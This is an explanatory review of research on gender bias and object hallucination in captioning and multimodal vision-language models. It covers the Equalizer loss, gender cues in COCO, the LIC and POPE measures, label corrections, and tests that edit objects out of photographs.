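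Some errors went against stereotypes. In a longer version of the paper (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), the human captions for kitchen photographs indicated 95 women for every 100 men, but the model mentioned only 59. If it had relied on the kitchen alone, it should have erred towards "woman". Its general preference for "man", the more common word in its training data, seems to have been stronger than the association between kitchens and women.

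### How the Equalizer works

Hendricks and colleagues then built the Equalizer, which adds two terms to the usual caption loss. It trains on each photograph both unaltered and with the person masked by filling their outline with the image's average colour.

The Appearance Confusion Loss applies to masked photographs. With the person hidden, the model should have no preference between the two words, so the penalty is the difference between their probabilities:

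|P(woman) − P(man)|

The Confident Loss applies to the original photographs and penalises the wrong word relative to the right one. For a photograph of a woman it is

P(man) / P(woman),

with the two reversed for a photograph of a man. Here are some possible values for a woman on a snowboard:

| Photograph | P(man) | P(woman) | P(person) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
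| Masked | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Visible | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.50 |
| Visible | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Visible | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

As the last row shows, the Confident Loss allows the model to give "person" a higher probability than "woman" even when the woman is visible, as long as "woman" is more probable than "man". The model still learns the caption's other words from the masked photographs in the usual way, which should teach it to recognise a dog or a frisbee without relying on the person next to the object.

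The table compares the Equalizer with the original model and two simpler remedies. One trained the model on equal numbers of men and women, and the other gave gendered words ten times their usual weight in the loss. The figures are percentages of the photographs of each gender.

| Model | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
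| Original | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Equal numbers | 47.7 | 33.8 | 18.5 | 75.9 | 4.4 | 19.7 |
| Extra weight | 60.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 87.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Equalizer | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

The overall error rate fell from 12.8% to 7.0%, and from 19.3% to 8.1% on a test set with equal numbers of men and women. For women, the share of wrong captions fell by 21 percentage points, with about half of those captions becoming correct and half becoming neutral. For men, errors rose slightly and many correct captions became neutral. Balancing the numbers of men and women made little difference, possibly because they still appeared with different objects.

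Most of the improvement came from the Confident Loss, which lowered the error rate to 7.6% on its own. The error rate with only the Appearance Confusion Loss is 12.4% in one version of the paper and 9.6% in the other.

Burns and colleagues report that the Equalizer had a slightly higher error rate than the original model on photographs with snowboards, 8.1% compared with 7.3%. Snowboards mostly appear with men in COCO, so a model that always writes "man" for these photographs will usually be right. A model that relies less on this regularity can therefore score worse on a test set that shares it.

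### Right for the right reasons

A caption can also be correct by luck. Both the original model and the Equalizer described one photograph as "A man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court", but only the Equalizer's explanation map highlighted the player. Hendricks and colleagues call a model "right for the right reasons" when it bases a word on appropriate evidence. For "man" or "woman", that evidence is the person.

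To measure this, they made a map for each gendered word and checked whether its strongest point fell inside the person's outline. It did so for 37.0% of the original model's maps and 47.5% of the Equalizer's, compared with 21.0% for points chosen at random. With another kind of map, made by covering one part of the image at a time, the figures were 42.8% and 53.7%. The Equalizer relied on the person more often, but about half of its maps still pointed somewhere else. (A later section discusses how far such maps can be trusted.)

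Masking the person in the image gives more direct evidence. The Equalizer still produced "man" about twice as often as "woman". The ratio was 3.45 to 1 without the Appearance Confusion Loss, and higher still for the original model.

### Gender cues throughout the photograph

The preference may have survived partly because masking the person leaves many other clues. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) removed different kinds of information from COCO photographs and trained classifiers to guess the photographs' gender labels. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher "female" score to a random photograph labeled female than to a random one labeled male. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

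| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4% |
| Photograph with the person's outline filled in | 79.6% |
| List of objects present | 75.4% |
| Person's silhouette only | 74.8% |
| Photograph with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| Size and position of that rectangle only | 58.0% |
| Average colour of the photograph | 58.0% |

Photographs of men often showed sports on grass, while women more often appeared close up and standing still. On average, women filled 18% of the picture and men 13%. The objects that most strongly indicated a man included skateboards, ties and snowboards, while those that most strongly indicated a woman included hair driers, handbags and teddy bears. Some of these cues worked beyond COCO. With a rectangle covering the person, a classifier trained on COCO had an AUC of 60.7% on OpenImages, another large dataset.

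The Equalizer's masks match the second row of the table, so the masked photographs still contained a lot of information about gender. The Appearance Confusion Loss trains the model to ignore this information, even though it improves the model's guesses on COCO. This is still a reasonable goal, since readers expect captions to describe what is visible.

Meister and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove gender cues from a dataset without also removing useful content. When they tried an existing method that learns which pixels to remove, 76.8% of the removed pixels were in the background. They recommend keeping the cues, using methods that take group differences into account, and reporting results for each group separately.

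They also question what a gender prediction means. If an image's average colour is enough to predict gender better than chance, the classifier may be predicting something like the gender of the person most likely to be holding an umbrella.

### Gender in the rest of the caption

A model can use the right gendered word and still describe men and women in stereotyped ways. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, designed a measure called LIC to detect this. It works as follows:

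1. A program replaces gendered words with a placeholder, so that "a woman in a white dress" becomes "a [gender] in a white dress".
2. It also replaces words in the human captions that the captioning model never uses, because people's larger vocabulary would make the comparison unfair.
3. One classifier learns to guess the gender label from the human captions, and another learns to do so from the model's captions.
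4. Each correct guess scores the classifier's confidence in it, and each wrong guess scores zero. The average is the bias score for that set of captions.
5. LIC is the model's score minus the human score. A positive value means that the model has amplified the bias.

If captions contained no clues to gender, the classifier would be right half the time with 50% confidence, for a score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25 on the paper's scale. Human captions scored about 39, so people describe men and women differently, or the photographs show them doing different things. Captions from all nine models scored higher than human captions, and the difference, called LIC, ranged from 3.7 to 11.8.

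The Equalizer had the highest LIC, 11.8, compared with 7.2 for a similar model without its two loss terms, although it made fewer gender errors (7.7% against 12.9%). Hirota and colleagues suggest that after the Equalizer generates "woman" or "man", it adds words associated with that gender, even for things that are not in the image.

LIC alone can't confirm this, because it doesn't measure whether a caption is true. If a woman is wearing a white dress, describing it accurately makes the caption easier to classify. The results also depend on the classifier. With another text encoder, the lowest-scoring model's LIC dropped to −0.8, which would mean no amplification. The Equalizer still had the highest LIC with all three encoders.

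Hirota and colleagues also hid the person and the object most closely associated with gender. For OSCAR, the most accurate captioning model they tested, the bias score fell from 48.5 to 39.0, still well above 25. They conclude that the language part of the model produces much of the bias. Meister and colleagues' results suggest that some may also come from the rest of the photograph, which can still show a sports field or a city street.

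### When the measures disagree

Hirota and colleagues compared the Equalizer with the similar model on several measures. One of these, directional bias amplification, measures separately whether objects influence the gendered word and whether gender influences the objects named. Lower values are better on every measure.

| Measure | Without the Equalizer's terms | Equalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gendered words | 12.9% | 7.7% |
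| Zhao and colleagues' bias amplification | 6.07 | 5.08 |
| Directional, objects to gender | 2.08 | 3.05 |
| Directional, gender to objects | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| LIC | 7.2 | 11.8 |

The Equalizer reduced bias by the first two measures but increased it by the other three. The measures disagree partly because they count different things. Zhao and colleagues' measure scores each word separately, so it treats "cooking" and "making dinner" as unrelated and misses combinations of words. It also counts anything that appears with men more than half the time as biased towards men. COCO has about 2.25 times as many men as women, so an object with no connection to gender would appear with men in 69% of cases and count as biased.

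Anyone who claims that a captioning model is less biased therefore needs to say which kind of bias they measured. The error rate matters most to a reader who wants to know who is in the picture, while LIC is more useful for studying how a large collection of captions portrays men and women.

### Uncertain labels and neutral words

All of these measures rely on gender labels that are themselves guesses from appearance. COCO has a category for people but none for men or women, so Zhao et al. and Hendricks et al. took the labels from the captions, and nobody asked the people in the photographs their gender. The labels also allow only two genders, and the researchers left out photographs whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman.

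Annotators also guess gender from the scene, as they did with the boss and the worker in Flickr30K. Burns and colleagues noticed that annotators sometimes called a snowboarder a man when nothing visible indicated the person's gender. A model is then scored as correct if it copies the guess and wrong if it writes "woman", even if the snowboarder was a woman. Error rates may therefore understate how much a model relies on the scene.

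Neutral words avoid the risk but can leave out useful information. A blind reader going through family photographs, for example, may want to know that the "person holding a baby" is a man. The Equalizer sometimes wrote "person" even when the evidence of gender was clear. Its score on METEOR, which measures similarity to human captions, also fell from 25.2 to 24.3, possibly because the human captions used gendered words where the model wrote "person".

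The Equalizer's use of neutral words matched the annotators' judgments to some extent. Burns and colleagues counted how many of each photograph's five annotators had mentioned gender, assuming that more would do so when it was obvious or important. When a single mention was enough to label a photograph "man" or "woman", the Equalizer was less accurate than the other models because it used too many neutral words. When the label required at least three mentions, it was the most accurate. These results don't measure what people who rely on captions would prefer.

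### Tests on multimodal models

Later tests suggest that gender associations remain in newer models but may not appear in ordinary descriptions. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) tested an encoder that places images and text in a shared space, where related items should be close together. They measured how close 220 photographs of faces were to 150 phrases about jobs and activities, such as domestic and technical work. Encoders like this often supply the image features for multimodal models, but the test did not include captioning.

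In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four open multimodal models with seven or eight billion parameters. They generated 60 images of faceless or obscured figures for each of 15 occupations, and a human annotator removed any with visible signs of gender. When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the models used gender-neutral words almost every time. The fourth, LLaVA-v1.6, called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners men.

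They then asked each model to guess "male" or "female" in one word. The table gives the range across the four models for some of the occupations.

| Occupation | Women among US workers | Figures guessed to be male |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 58–88% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% |

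The models mostly defaulted to "male", as the 2018 model did in kitchens. If they had simply exaggerated the link between job and gender, they would have guessed "female" for nearly every hairdresser. In one case, Qwen2-VL wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women and that the job is not gender-specific, then guessed "male" for the florist.

The default does not fully explain the guesses. Qwen2-VL guessed "female" for 37% of the pilots but only 12% of the hairdressers, which neither stereotypes nor employment figures would predict. The generated figures may have differed in build, posture or clothing, and Meister and colleagues' silhouette result suggests that such details can affect a model even when a person sees no clear sign of gender. Forced guesses also measure something different from captioning, because most of the models avoided gendered words when they had the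 choice.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also measured how closely the models' internal image features matched male and female words. For occupations such as babysitting, the features were sometimes closer to female words even though the model guessed "male". The female association peaked in the middle layers and weakened near the output, while the male association kept growing. The researchers suggest this may explain why the models default to "male". In a related test, changing a figure's clothes from blue to pink substantially weakened the male association.

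None of this shows how often current models misdescribe a clearly visible woman on a snowboard. Marin-Llobet and colleagues report that models are largely accurate when gender is clear, but their main experiment uses figures whose gender is hidden. A closer follow-up to the 2018 work would ask models for ordinary captions of photographs showing clearly visible people in jobs and sports where their gender is uncommon.

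## Testing with expected objects that are absent or edited out

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a model relies on an object or on its usual surroundings. They can ask the model about an expected object that happens to be missing from a real photograph, or edit an object out of a photograph and compare the model's output before and after.

### Yes-or-no questions about absent objects

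Li, Du and colleagues (2023) took the first approach in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They had found that a multimodal model's CHAIR score depended on the wording of the caption request. Of the objects LLaVA named, 10.5% were absent from the image when they asked for "a short caption" and 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description". Their own test, POPE, replaces the caption with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?"

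POPE covers 500 COCO photographs, with six questions for each. Three are about objects that COCO's labels list as present, and three are about objects they don't list. There are three versions of the test, which share the questions about present objects but choose the absent ones differently:

- The random version uses any objects missing from the photograph.
- The popular version uses the dataset's most common objects, leaving out those in the photograph.
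- The adversarial version uses the missing objects that most often appear together with the things in the photograph.

For a photograph of a laid dining table, a question might be about a zebra in the random version, a car in the popular version, and a fork in the adversarial version.

Li and colleagues tested five models, and the table shows how often three of them answered "yes". The percentages for absent objects follow from the published accuracy and recall.

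| Model | Present objects | Absent, random | Absent, popular | Absent, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 94% | 16% | 31% | 45% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 83% | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| LLaVA | 100% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

InstructBLIP wrongly accepted absent objects nearly three times as often in the adversarial version as in the random one. A model may answer "yes" to chairs because chairs are common, whatever the photograph shows, and this would raise its errors in both the popular and the adversarial versions. Only the further rise from popular to adversarial, 13 percentage points for InstructBLIP and 4 for MiniGPT-4, suggests that a model relies on particular pairings of objects. This separation is rough, because common objects appear with almost everything and so rank high on both lists.

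Some of the gap may come from how hard the objects are to see rather than from learned pairings. A zebra is large and easy to rule out in a dining room, but a fork can be a few pixels wide or lie behind a plate. A model that detected each object only from its own visual evidence could make more mistakes about forks than about zebras.

LLaVA had a different problem, in that it answered "yes" to nearly every question. POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 66.7, and LLaVA scored between 67.0 and 68.7. LLaVA's F1 also hardly changed across four wordings of the question, which Li and colleagues cite as evidence that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. This is weak evidence, because a model that answers "yes" to everything will score about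 the same however the question is worded.

It is also unclear how well a model's yes-or-no answers predict its captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, and it answered "yes" for all 664 objects it did mention. MiniGPT-4 was almost as consistent. But these figures don't measure how often a model that wrongly says a fork is present when asked would mention one unprompted.

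### Wrong labels and the size of the gap

POPE relies on COCO's labels to decide which answers are right. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check the labels against the photographs. Of the questions whose recorded answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella.

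The questions with "no" as the recorded answer were more reliable, especially in the random version, where 0.3% were wrong and 1.3% ambiguous, compared with 2.2% and 7.3% in the adversarial version. Expected objects are more likely to be in a photograph, even when the annotators overlooked them. The missed objects included people behind glass, chairs hidden behind a tennis player and a strip of carrot in coleslaw.

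Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. The table gives the share of absent objects that three of the models accepted as present, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Labels | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Adversarial minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | original | 4.0% | 15.3% | 24.1% | 20.1 |
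| InternVL2.5-26B | corrected | 6.9% | 14.1% | 21.2% | 14.3 |
| Ovis2-4B | original | 1.6% | 5.9% | 9.7% | 8.1 |
| Ovis2-4B | corrected | 3.0% | 5.2% | 8.2% | 5.2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | original | 0.8% | 4.5% | 7.5% | 6.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | corrected | 2.0% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 3.6 |

Label errors therefore account for roughly 30 to 45% of the gap in these models, and the rest remains after the correction. The error rate in the random version rises because the labels for about 140 questions, such as the one about the scooter, changed from "yes" to "no" in all three versions. Models often mistake a scooter for a motorcycle because the two objects are similar, which has little to do with the scene.

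Correcting the labels also changed the models' ranking by average F1. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first.

Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a method for making multimodal models faster and more reliable. When its system answered POPE questions after a single view of the image, 234 answers counted as wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 of those answers were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and 56 were real errors. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models now answer over 90% of both kinds of question correctly, and recommend using harder tests alongside POPE.

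### One photograph in four versions

Better labels do not solve the problem of the zebra and the fork, but edited copies of one photograph can avoid it because they change the scene and keep the object the same.

Suppose an editor starts with a photograph of a surfboard on a beach and edits it to make the other three combinations of board and setting from the first section. Two models each write 100 captions for every version. The table gives invented figures for how many captions mention a surfboard.

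| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Beach with surfboard | 95 | 95 |
| Beach without surfboard | 10 | 60 |
| Car park with surfboard | 90 | 40 |
| Car park without surfboard | 1 | 1 |

The effect of the object is the average difference that the board makes across the two scenes. The effect of the scene is the average difference that the beach makes, with and without the board. For Model B they are

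object effect = [(95 − 60) + (40 − 1)] / 2 = 37

scene effect = [(95 − 40) + (60 − 1)] / 2 = 57

For Model A they are 87 and 7. Captions of the original photograph do not show this, because both models mention the surfboard in 95 of 100 captions.

The four separate counts are also worth reporting, because the averages can hide how the model combines object and scene. A model with counts of 95, 5, 5 and 1 would almost never mention the surfboard unless it detected both the board and the beach. Its object effect and scene effect would both be 47, which would wrongly suggest that it used each half the time.

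The empty car park is a check. If a model often mentioned a surfboard there, it might be naming surfboards everywhere, or the editor might have left part of the board in the image.

None of the studies below includes all four versions for the same object. Those that remove an object have the first two, and those that change its surroundings have the first and third.

### Replacing an object's usual companion

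Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, replaced one object in a photograph and asked models about the things around it. In their example, a bear takes the place of a person on skis. They made the images as follows:

1. They chose an object to replace (the skier) and a second object that often appears with it (the skis). They call the second one the contextual object.
2. From the objects that appear least often with skis, Google's model Gemini chose one that would suit the picture (the bear).
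3. Gemini described the original photograph and then rewrote the description with the bear in place of the skier.
4. A segmentation model outlined the skier, and the researchers enlarged the outline so that the old shape would not dictate the new one.
5. An inpainting model, which fills in part of an image, painted the bear to match the new description.
6. People removed the poor results.

This produced 1,387 edited images from 757 COCO photographs. With their questions they make up 9,709 image-question pairs, of three kinds.

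| Question about | Example | Right answer | Images used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contextual object | the skis | yes | original and edited |
| Two absent objects that often appear with the replaced one | perhaps a handbag and a chair | no | original and edited |
| The inserted object | the bear | yes | edited only |

Each kind of question has its own measure:

contextual change = accuracy on originals − accuracy on edited images

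absent-object change = accuracy on edited images − accuracy on originals

miss rate = 1 − accuracy on the inserted object

The first two are versions of the average causal effect, which in causal inference is the average difference an intervention makes to an outcome. Here the intervention is the edit, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average outcome is the model's accuracy. If a model recognises skis partly by the person on them, its accuracy on skis should fall when the edit removes the person. If it uses the person as evidence of a handbag, it should accept fewer handbags as present once the person is removed.

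| Model | Contextual, original | Contextual, edited | Absent, original | Absent, edited | Inserted object missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 90.9% | 86.4% | 81.1% | 82.2% | 6.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.8% | 79.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 14.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0% | 85.6% | 75.2% | 85.4% | 7.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 89.8% | 86.6% | 78.1% | 80.9% | 14.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 88.9% | 86.1% | 72.4% | 79.5% | 29.3% |
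| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 81.8% | 77.9% | 93.7% | 94.0% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 68.2% | 97.6% | 98.1% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 75.5% | 91.0% | 92.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9% | 73.8% | 87.4% | 87.7% | 21.4% |

All nine models changed in the predicted direction on the first two measures. Accuracy on contextual objects fell by 1.8 to 8.1 percentage points, with the largest drop for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Accuracy on absent objects rose by 10.2 points for Kimi-VL-A3B and 7.1 for InternVL2.5-8B, but by 1.5 points or less for six of the other models. The replaced object clearly had some influence on a few models, though most of their errors had other causes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 30% of the contextual objects in the unedited photographs.

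The miss rate is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues call it a hallucination rate, but it counts "no" answers about objects that are present, which are omissions. It also lacks a comparison with the same kind of object in a normal setting. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 27.3% of the inserted objects, a slightly smaller share than it missed of the contextual objects in unedited photographs, so its high miss rate may simply reflect a tendency to answer "no". GPT-4o also missed a smaller share of inserted objects than of contextual ones. InternVL2.5-8B, however, missed 29.3% of the inserted objects and 11.1% of the contextual objects in the originals, so the unusual setting or the quality of the painting may have affected it.

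This weakens the paper's conclusion that newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL may be more susceptible to spurious correlations than older ones such as LLaVA-NeXT. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse than LLaVA-NeXT-8B only on the miss rate. It had a smaller absent-object change than LLaVA-NeXT-8B and the smallest contextual change of all nine models.

Xu and colleagues also had the seven open models describe the images freely. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named an absent object in 54.7% of its descriptions of edited images, compared with 44.1% for edited and original images together, which implies about 25% for the originals. By the same calculation, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's rate rose from about 5% to 26.9%. These increases are much larger than the changes in the yes-or-no answers, but measuring them requires an accurate list of what each edited image contains. If the inpainting model adds something that isn't on the list,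 a model that correctly mentions it will be counted as naming an absent object.

### Erasing one half of a familiar pair

A more direct test removes an object without replacing it. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this with pairs of objects that often appear together in Visual Genome, a collection of photographs labeled with objects and their relations. A multimodal model wrote the editing instructions, an image editor carried them out, and people checked the results. The erasure task has 1,595 images with 12 questions each.

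In one example, the editor removed the wheels from a blue skateboard lying on a carpet. The questions about the wheels took four forms, and the models' average accuracy differed greatly from one form to another.

| Form of question | Example, in shortened form | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Are there four wheels beneath the skateboard? | 57.8% |
| Reminder of what is normal | Skateboards usually have four wheels. What is beneath this one? | 69.3% |
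| False premise | What are the wheels made of? (One option is that there are no wheels.) | 55.6% |
| Absurd alternative | Are there wheels or chicken wings? (The right answer is "neither".) | 31.6% |

These differences show that the score combines at least two weaknesses. A model may infer that the skateboard has wheels because skateboards normally do, or it may accept a question's assumption that the wheels are there. If the options are wheels and chicken wings, a model could pick wheels as the more plausible answer even if it had detected none. The direct question best measures the first weakness, and models answered it incorrectly about 42% of the time.

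Zhou and colleagues expected the reminder about normal skateboards to mislead the models, but it produced the best results. They suggest the reminder made the models more vigilant. It may also have made the question easier to recognise as a trick.

Accuracy also varied with the question format, averaging 61.5% on yes-or-no questions, 50.4% on multiple choice and 22.1% when the model had to write a short answer. Captioning is most like writing a short answer, although a captioning model doesn't have to respond to a misleading question.

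The researchers tested each model with and without written step-by-step reasoning where they could. Ma and colleagues' study of false objects in reasoning did not make this comparison, though the new comparison covers only questions, not descriptions.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct | 64.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 55.6% | 47.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 51.6% | 48.2% |
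| Qwen3VL-4B | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 47.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 29.3% | 43.8% |

Of the 11 models scored both with and without reasoning, six scored lower with it and five scored higher, so reasoning had no consistent effect on this task. Newer or larger models were not always better, as Qwen3.5-27B scored below the older and much smaller Qwen3VL-4B. All the models were open, so the results may not apply to the leading closed systems.

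Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to co-occurrence, but the task includes only pairs of objects that often appear together. A model that was bad at noticing missing objects of any kind would also do poorly. Testing the models on rare pairs with one object erased would help to distinguish these explanations. If they made just as many errors on those pairs, co-occurrence would not be the main cause.

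### How a description changes when an object disappears

Yes-or-no tests draw attention to an object that a caption might never have mentioned. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) avoided this by collecting free descriptions from people and models before and after removing an object. The 19 models included closed ones released in 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

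The researchers started with 307 photographs of complex scenes. An image editor removed one object at a time, producing 1,306 edited versions. The researchers asked 227 people and all the models to give their best guess, in one sentence, of what might be happening in each picture, and to leave out objects that did not help explain it. Nobody saw two versions of the same scene.

Their measure, Counterfactual Semantic Saliency (CSS), is higher when removing an object changes the descriptions more. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers compare every description of the original with every description of the edited version and calculate

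CSS = 1 − average similarity between the two sets.

If a model describes each version of the image five times, the average similarity covers 25 comparisons. Suppose the average is 0.6 after removing a fishing rod and 0.9 after removing a bird. The rod then scores 0.4 and the bird 0.1, so the rod matters more to the description.

For each scene, the researchers identified the object with the highest score. Two groups of people agreed on this object in 73% of the scenes, but the models agreed with people in only 57 to 65%. The models also agreed with people less than people agreed with each other on how to rank all the removed objects. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, agreement was 0.58 between people and 0.37 to 0.51 between the models and people.

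One scene included a fishing rod and a large white bird. Without the rod, people described something like a pile of rubbish instead of fishing equipment. The rod was the most important object for people but not for any of the 19 models. The models often still identified the scene as fishing from what remained, and some described the rod as if it were still there.

If a model's description changes little after an object is removed, the model may still be naming the object, may never have mentioned it, or may have made a reasonable inference from the remaining clues. Only naming the removed object is a hallucination, and the instruction asked for a best guess, so inference was part of the task. CSS therefore shows that even recent closed models weigh the contents of a scene differently from people, but it doesn't show how often they hallucinate objects. Counting mentions of the removed object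 in the same descriptions would be a useful next step.

### Cues other than a paired object

A model's mistakes can depend on an object's own properties as well as on which objects usually appear together. Wen and colleagues tested whether four properties of an object predicted how much removing it changed the descriptions. Compared with people, the models responded more to objects that were large, central or strongly contrasting, and less to whether the object was a person. The models that gave the most extra weight to size also tended to agree least with people about which object was most important (a correlation of −0.61). The other three properties were not clearly related to agreement. With only 19 models and four properties, the result for size is suggestive but not firm.

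A preference for large objects could contribute to shortcuts, because a beach fills most of the picture and a surfboard may fill very little. This is an inference, since the study excluded backgrounds such as sky and sea and did not measure how scenes affect the naming of absent objects.

The ReactBench study looked for broader cues in the models' written reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had a language model classify the wrong answers in the erasure task:

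| What the reasoning relied on | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| A visible object suggested its missing part | 26.9% |
| An activity suggested a missing participant | 33.2% |
| The whole scene suggested the object | 34.8% |
| None of these | 5.1% |

If these labels are right, most of the errors came from an activity or a scene, which counts of object pairs would capture only indirectly. But a model's written reasoning may not reliably show what influenced its answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measured how much removing an object changed the answers of eight open models, and compared this with whether their explanations mentioned the object. When the models reasoned before answering, the correlation averaged only 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on another. Some explanations left out the removed object even when removing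 it had greatly changed the answer.

MM-SpuBench, a 2024 benchmark, also covers spurious biases in multimodal models. Xu and colleagues point out that it mainly detects such biases and does not measure how strongly each one affects an answer.

### Traces left by the editor

All the experiments with edited images assume that the edit changed only what it was meant to. Removing a surfboard may leave its shadow on the sand, and a shadow of the right shape is real evidence of a surfboard, so a model that still names the board may be using the image well. In ReactBench's skateboard example, "a slight shadow" is an accepted answer to the question about what is under the board.

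An image editor can also change more than the object it removes. When Wen and colleagues removed a television with a pink light behind it, the editor also removed the glow from the wall. This is physically correct, but the descriptions may then change because of the wall as well as the television. The researchers measured changes outside the removed object in all 1,306 edited images and found that they correlated only weakly with the object's size (−0.17). These changes also affected people and nearly all the models to a similar degree, so they can't explain why the models responded more to size than people did.

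The editing model learned from photographs too, so it may fill an edited area with whatever usually belongs there. To test whether their results depended on one editing model, Wen and colleagues remade all the edited images with an older model of a different type. The gap between people and models remained, as did the differences in how they responded to size, position, contrast and people in the images.

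Even an edit that removes nothing can alter a model's answer, because the editor redraws the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* controls for this by having the editor reproduce 500 photographs without removing anything, then comparing the effect on Qwen3.5-9B's answers with the effect of removing an object. The researchers measured each effect as half the sum of the absolute changes in the answer probabilities, so a move from 80% "yes" and 20% "no" to 60% and 40% is an effect of 0.2.

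| How the model answered | Edit | Average shift | Top answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | nothing removed | 0.035 | 3.6% |
| Answer first | object removed | 0.096 | 9.4% |
| Reasoning first | nothing removed | 0.079 | 8.0% |
| Reasoning first | object removed | 0.138 | 13.8% |

Removing an object had a clearly larger effect than redrawing the picture. But the effect of redrawing alone was more than a third as large when the model answered before reasoning, and more than half as large when it reasoned first. A study that doesn't control for redrawing can therefore overestimate how much a model depends on the removed object.

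*Causal-HalBench* would benefit from a similar control, since its contextual changes are only a few percentage points. Random changes caused by redrawing should partly cancel out in an average, but damage to the contextual object would not. If the enlarged outline around the skier covers part of the skis, the skis become harder to recognise whatever replaces the skier. Replacing the skier with another skier by the same method would show how much of the drop comes from the editing. Xu and colleagues used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with words, to check that the edited area matched the new object, but this check provides little information about whether the skis were damaged.

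Human checks catch many obvious failures. In the study with the redrawn photographs, three people examined 60 pairs of images. They judged that the editor had removed the right object in 93.3% of cases and that the question still made sense in 86.1%. Wen and colleagues had two people examine every edited image and reviewed any that either had flagged.

Some edited images are also strange. A model may fail to recognise skis under a bear because such pictures are rare in its training data, and this could make it worse at recognising everything else in the image too. Removing an object is safer in this respect than inserting one, since a beach without a surfboard looks ordinary. ReactBench's results are harder to apply to everyday photographs because a skateboard without wheels is an unusual sight.

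The need for clean edits also limits which objects researchers can test. In the study with the redrawn photographs, only 35.5% of the candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from the other passed the automatic filters, which rejected images where more than a fifth of the pixels had changed. Wen and colleagues excluded objects that covered more than 30% of the picture. These limits favour small, separate objects like backpacks and cups. Dining tables, which the 2018 captioning models falsely named more than almost anything else, are large and usually have other objects on them, so these methods will often exclude them.

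## Testing without the image and looking inside the model

Editing one object out of a photograph tests whether a model relies on that object. In the cruder no-image test, researchers give the model the same request without the photograph and check how much of its answer stays the same. If the model still answers "a surfboard" when asked what the man on the beach is carrying, the words of the question were enough to produce that answer.

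### Withholding the image or swapping it

A model can pass the no-image test just by detecting that no image is attached. A stricter version pairs the question about the man on the beach with an unrelated image, such as a photograph of a kitchen. The input then has its usual form, so the model has to use the content of the picture to determine that there is no man in it.

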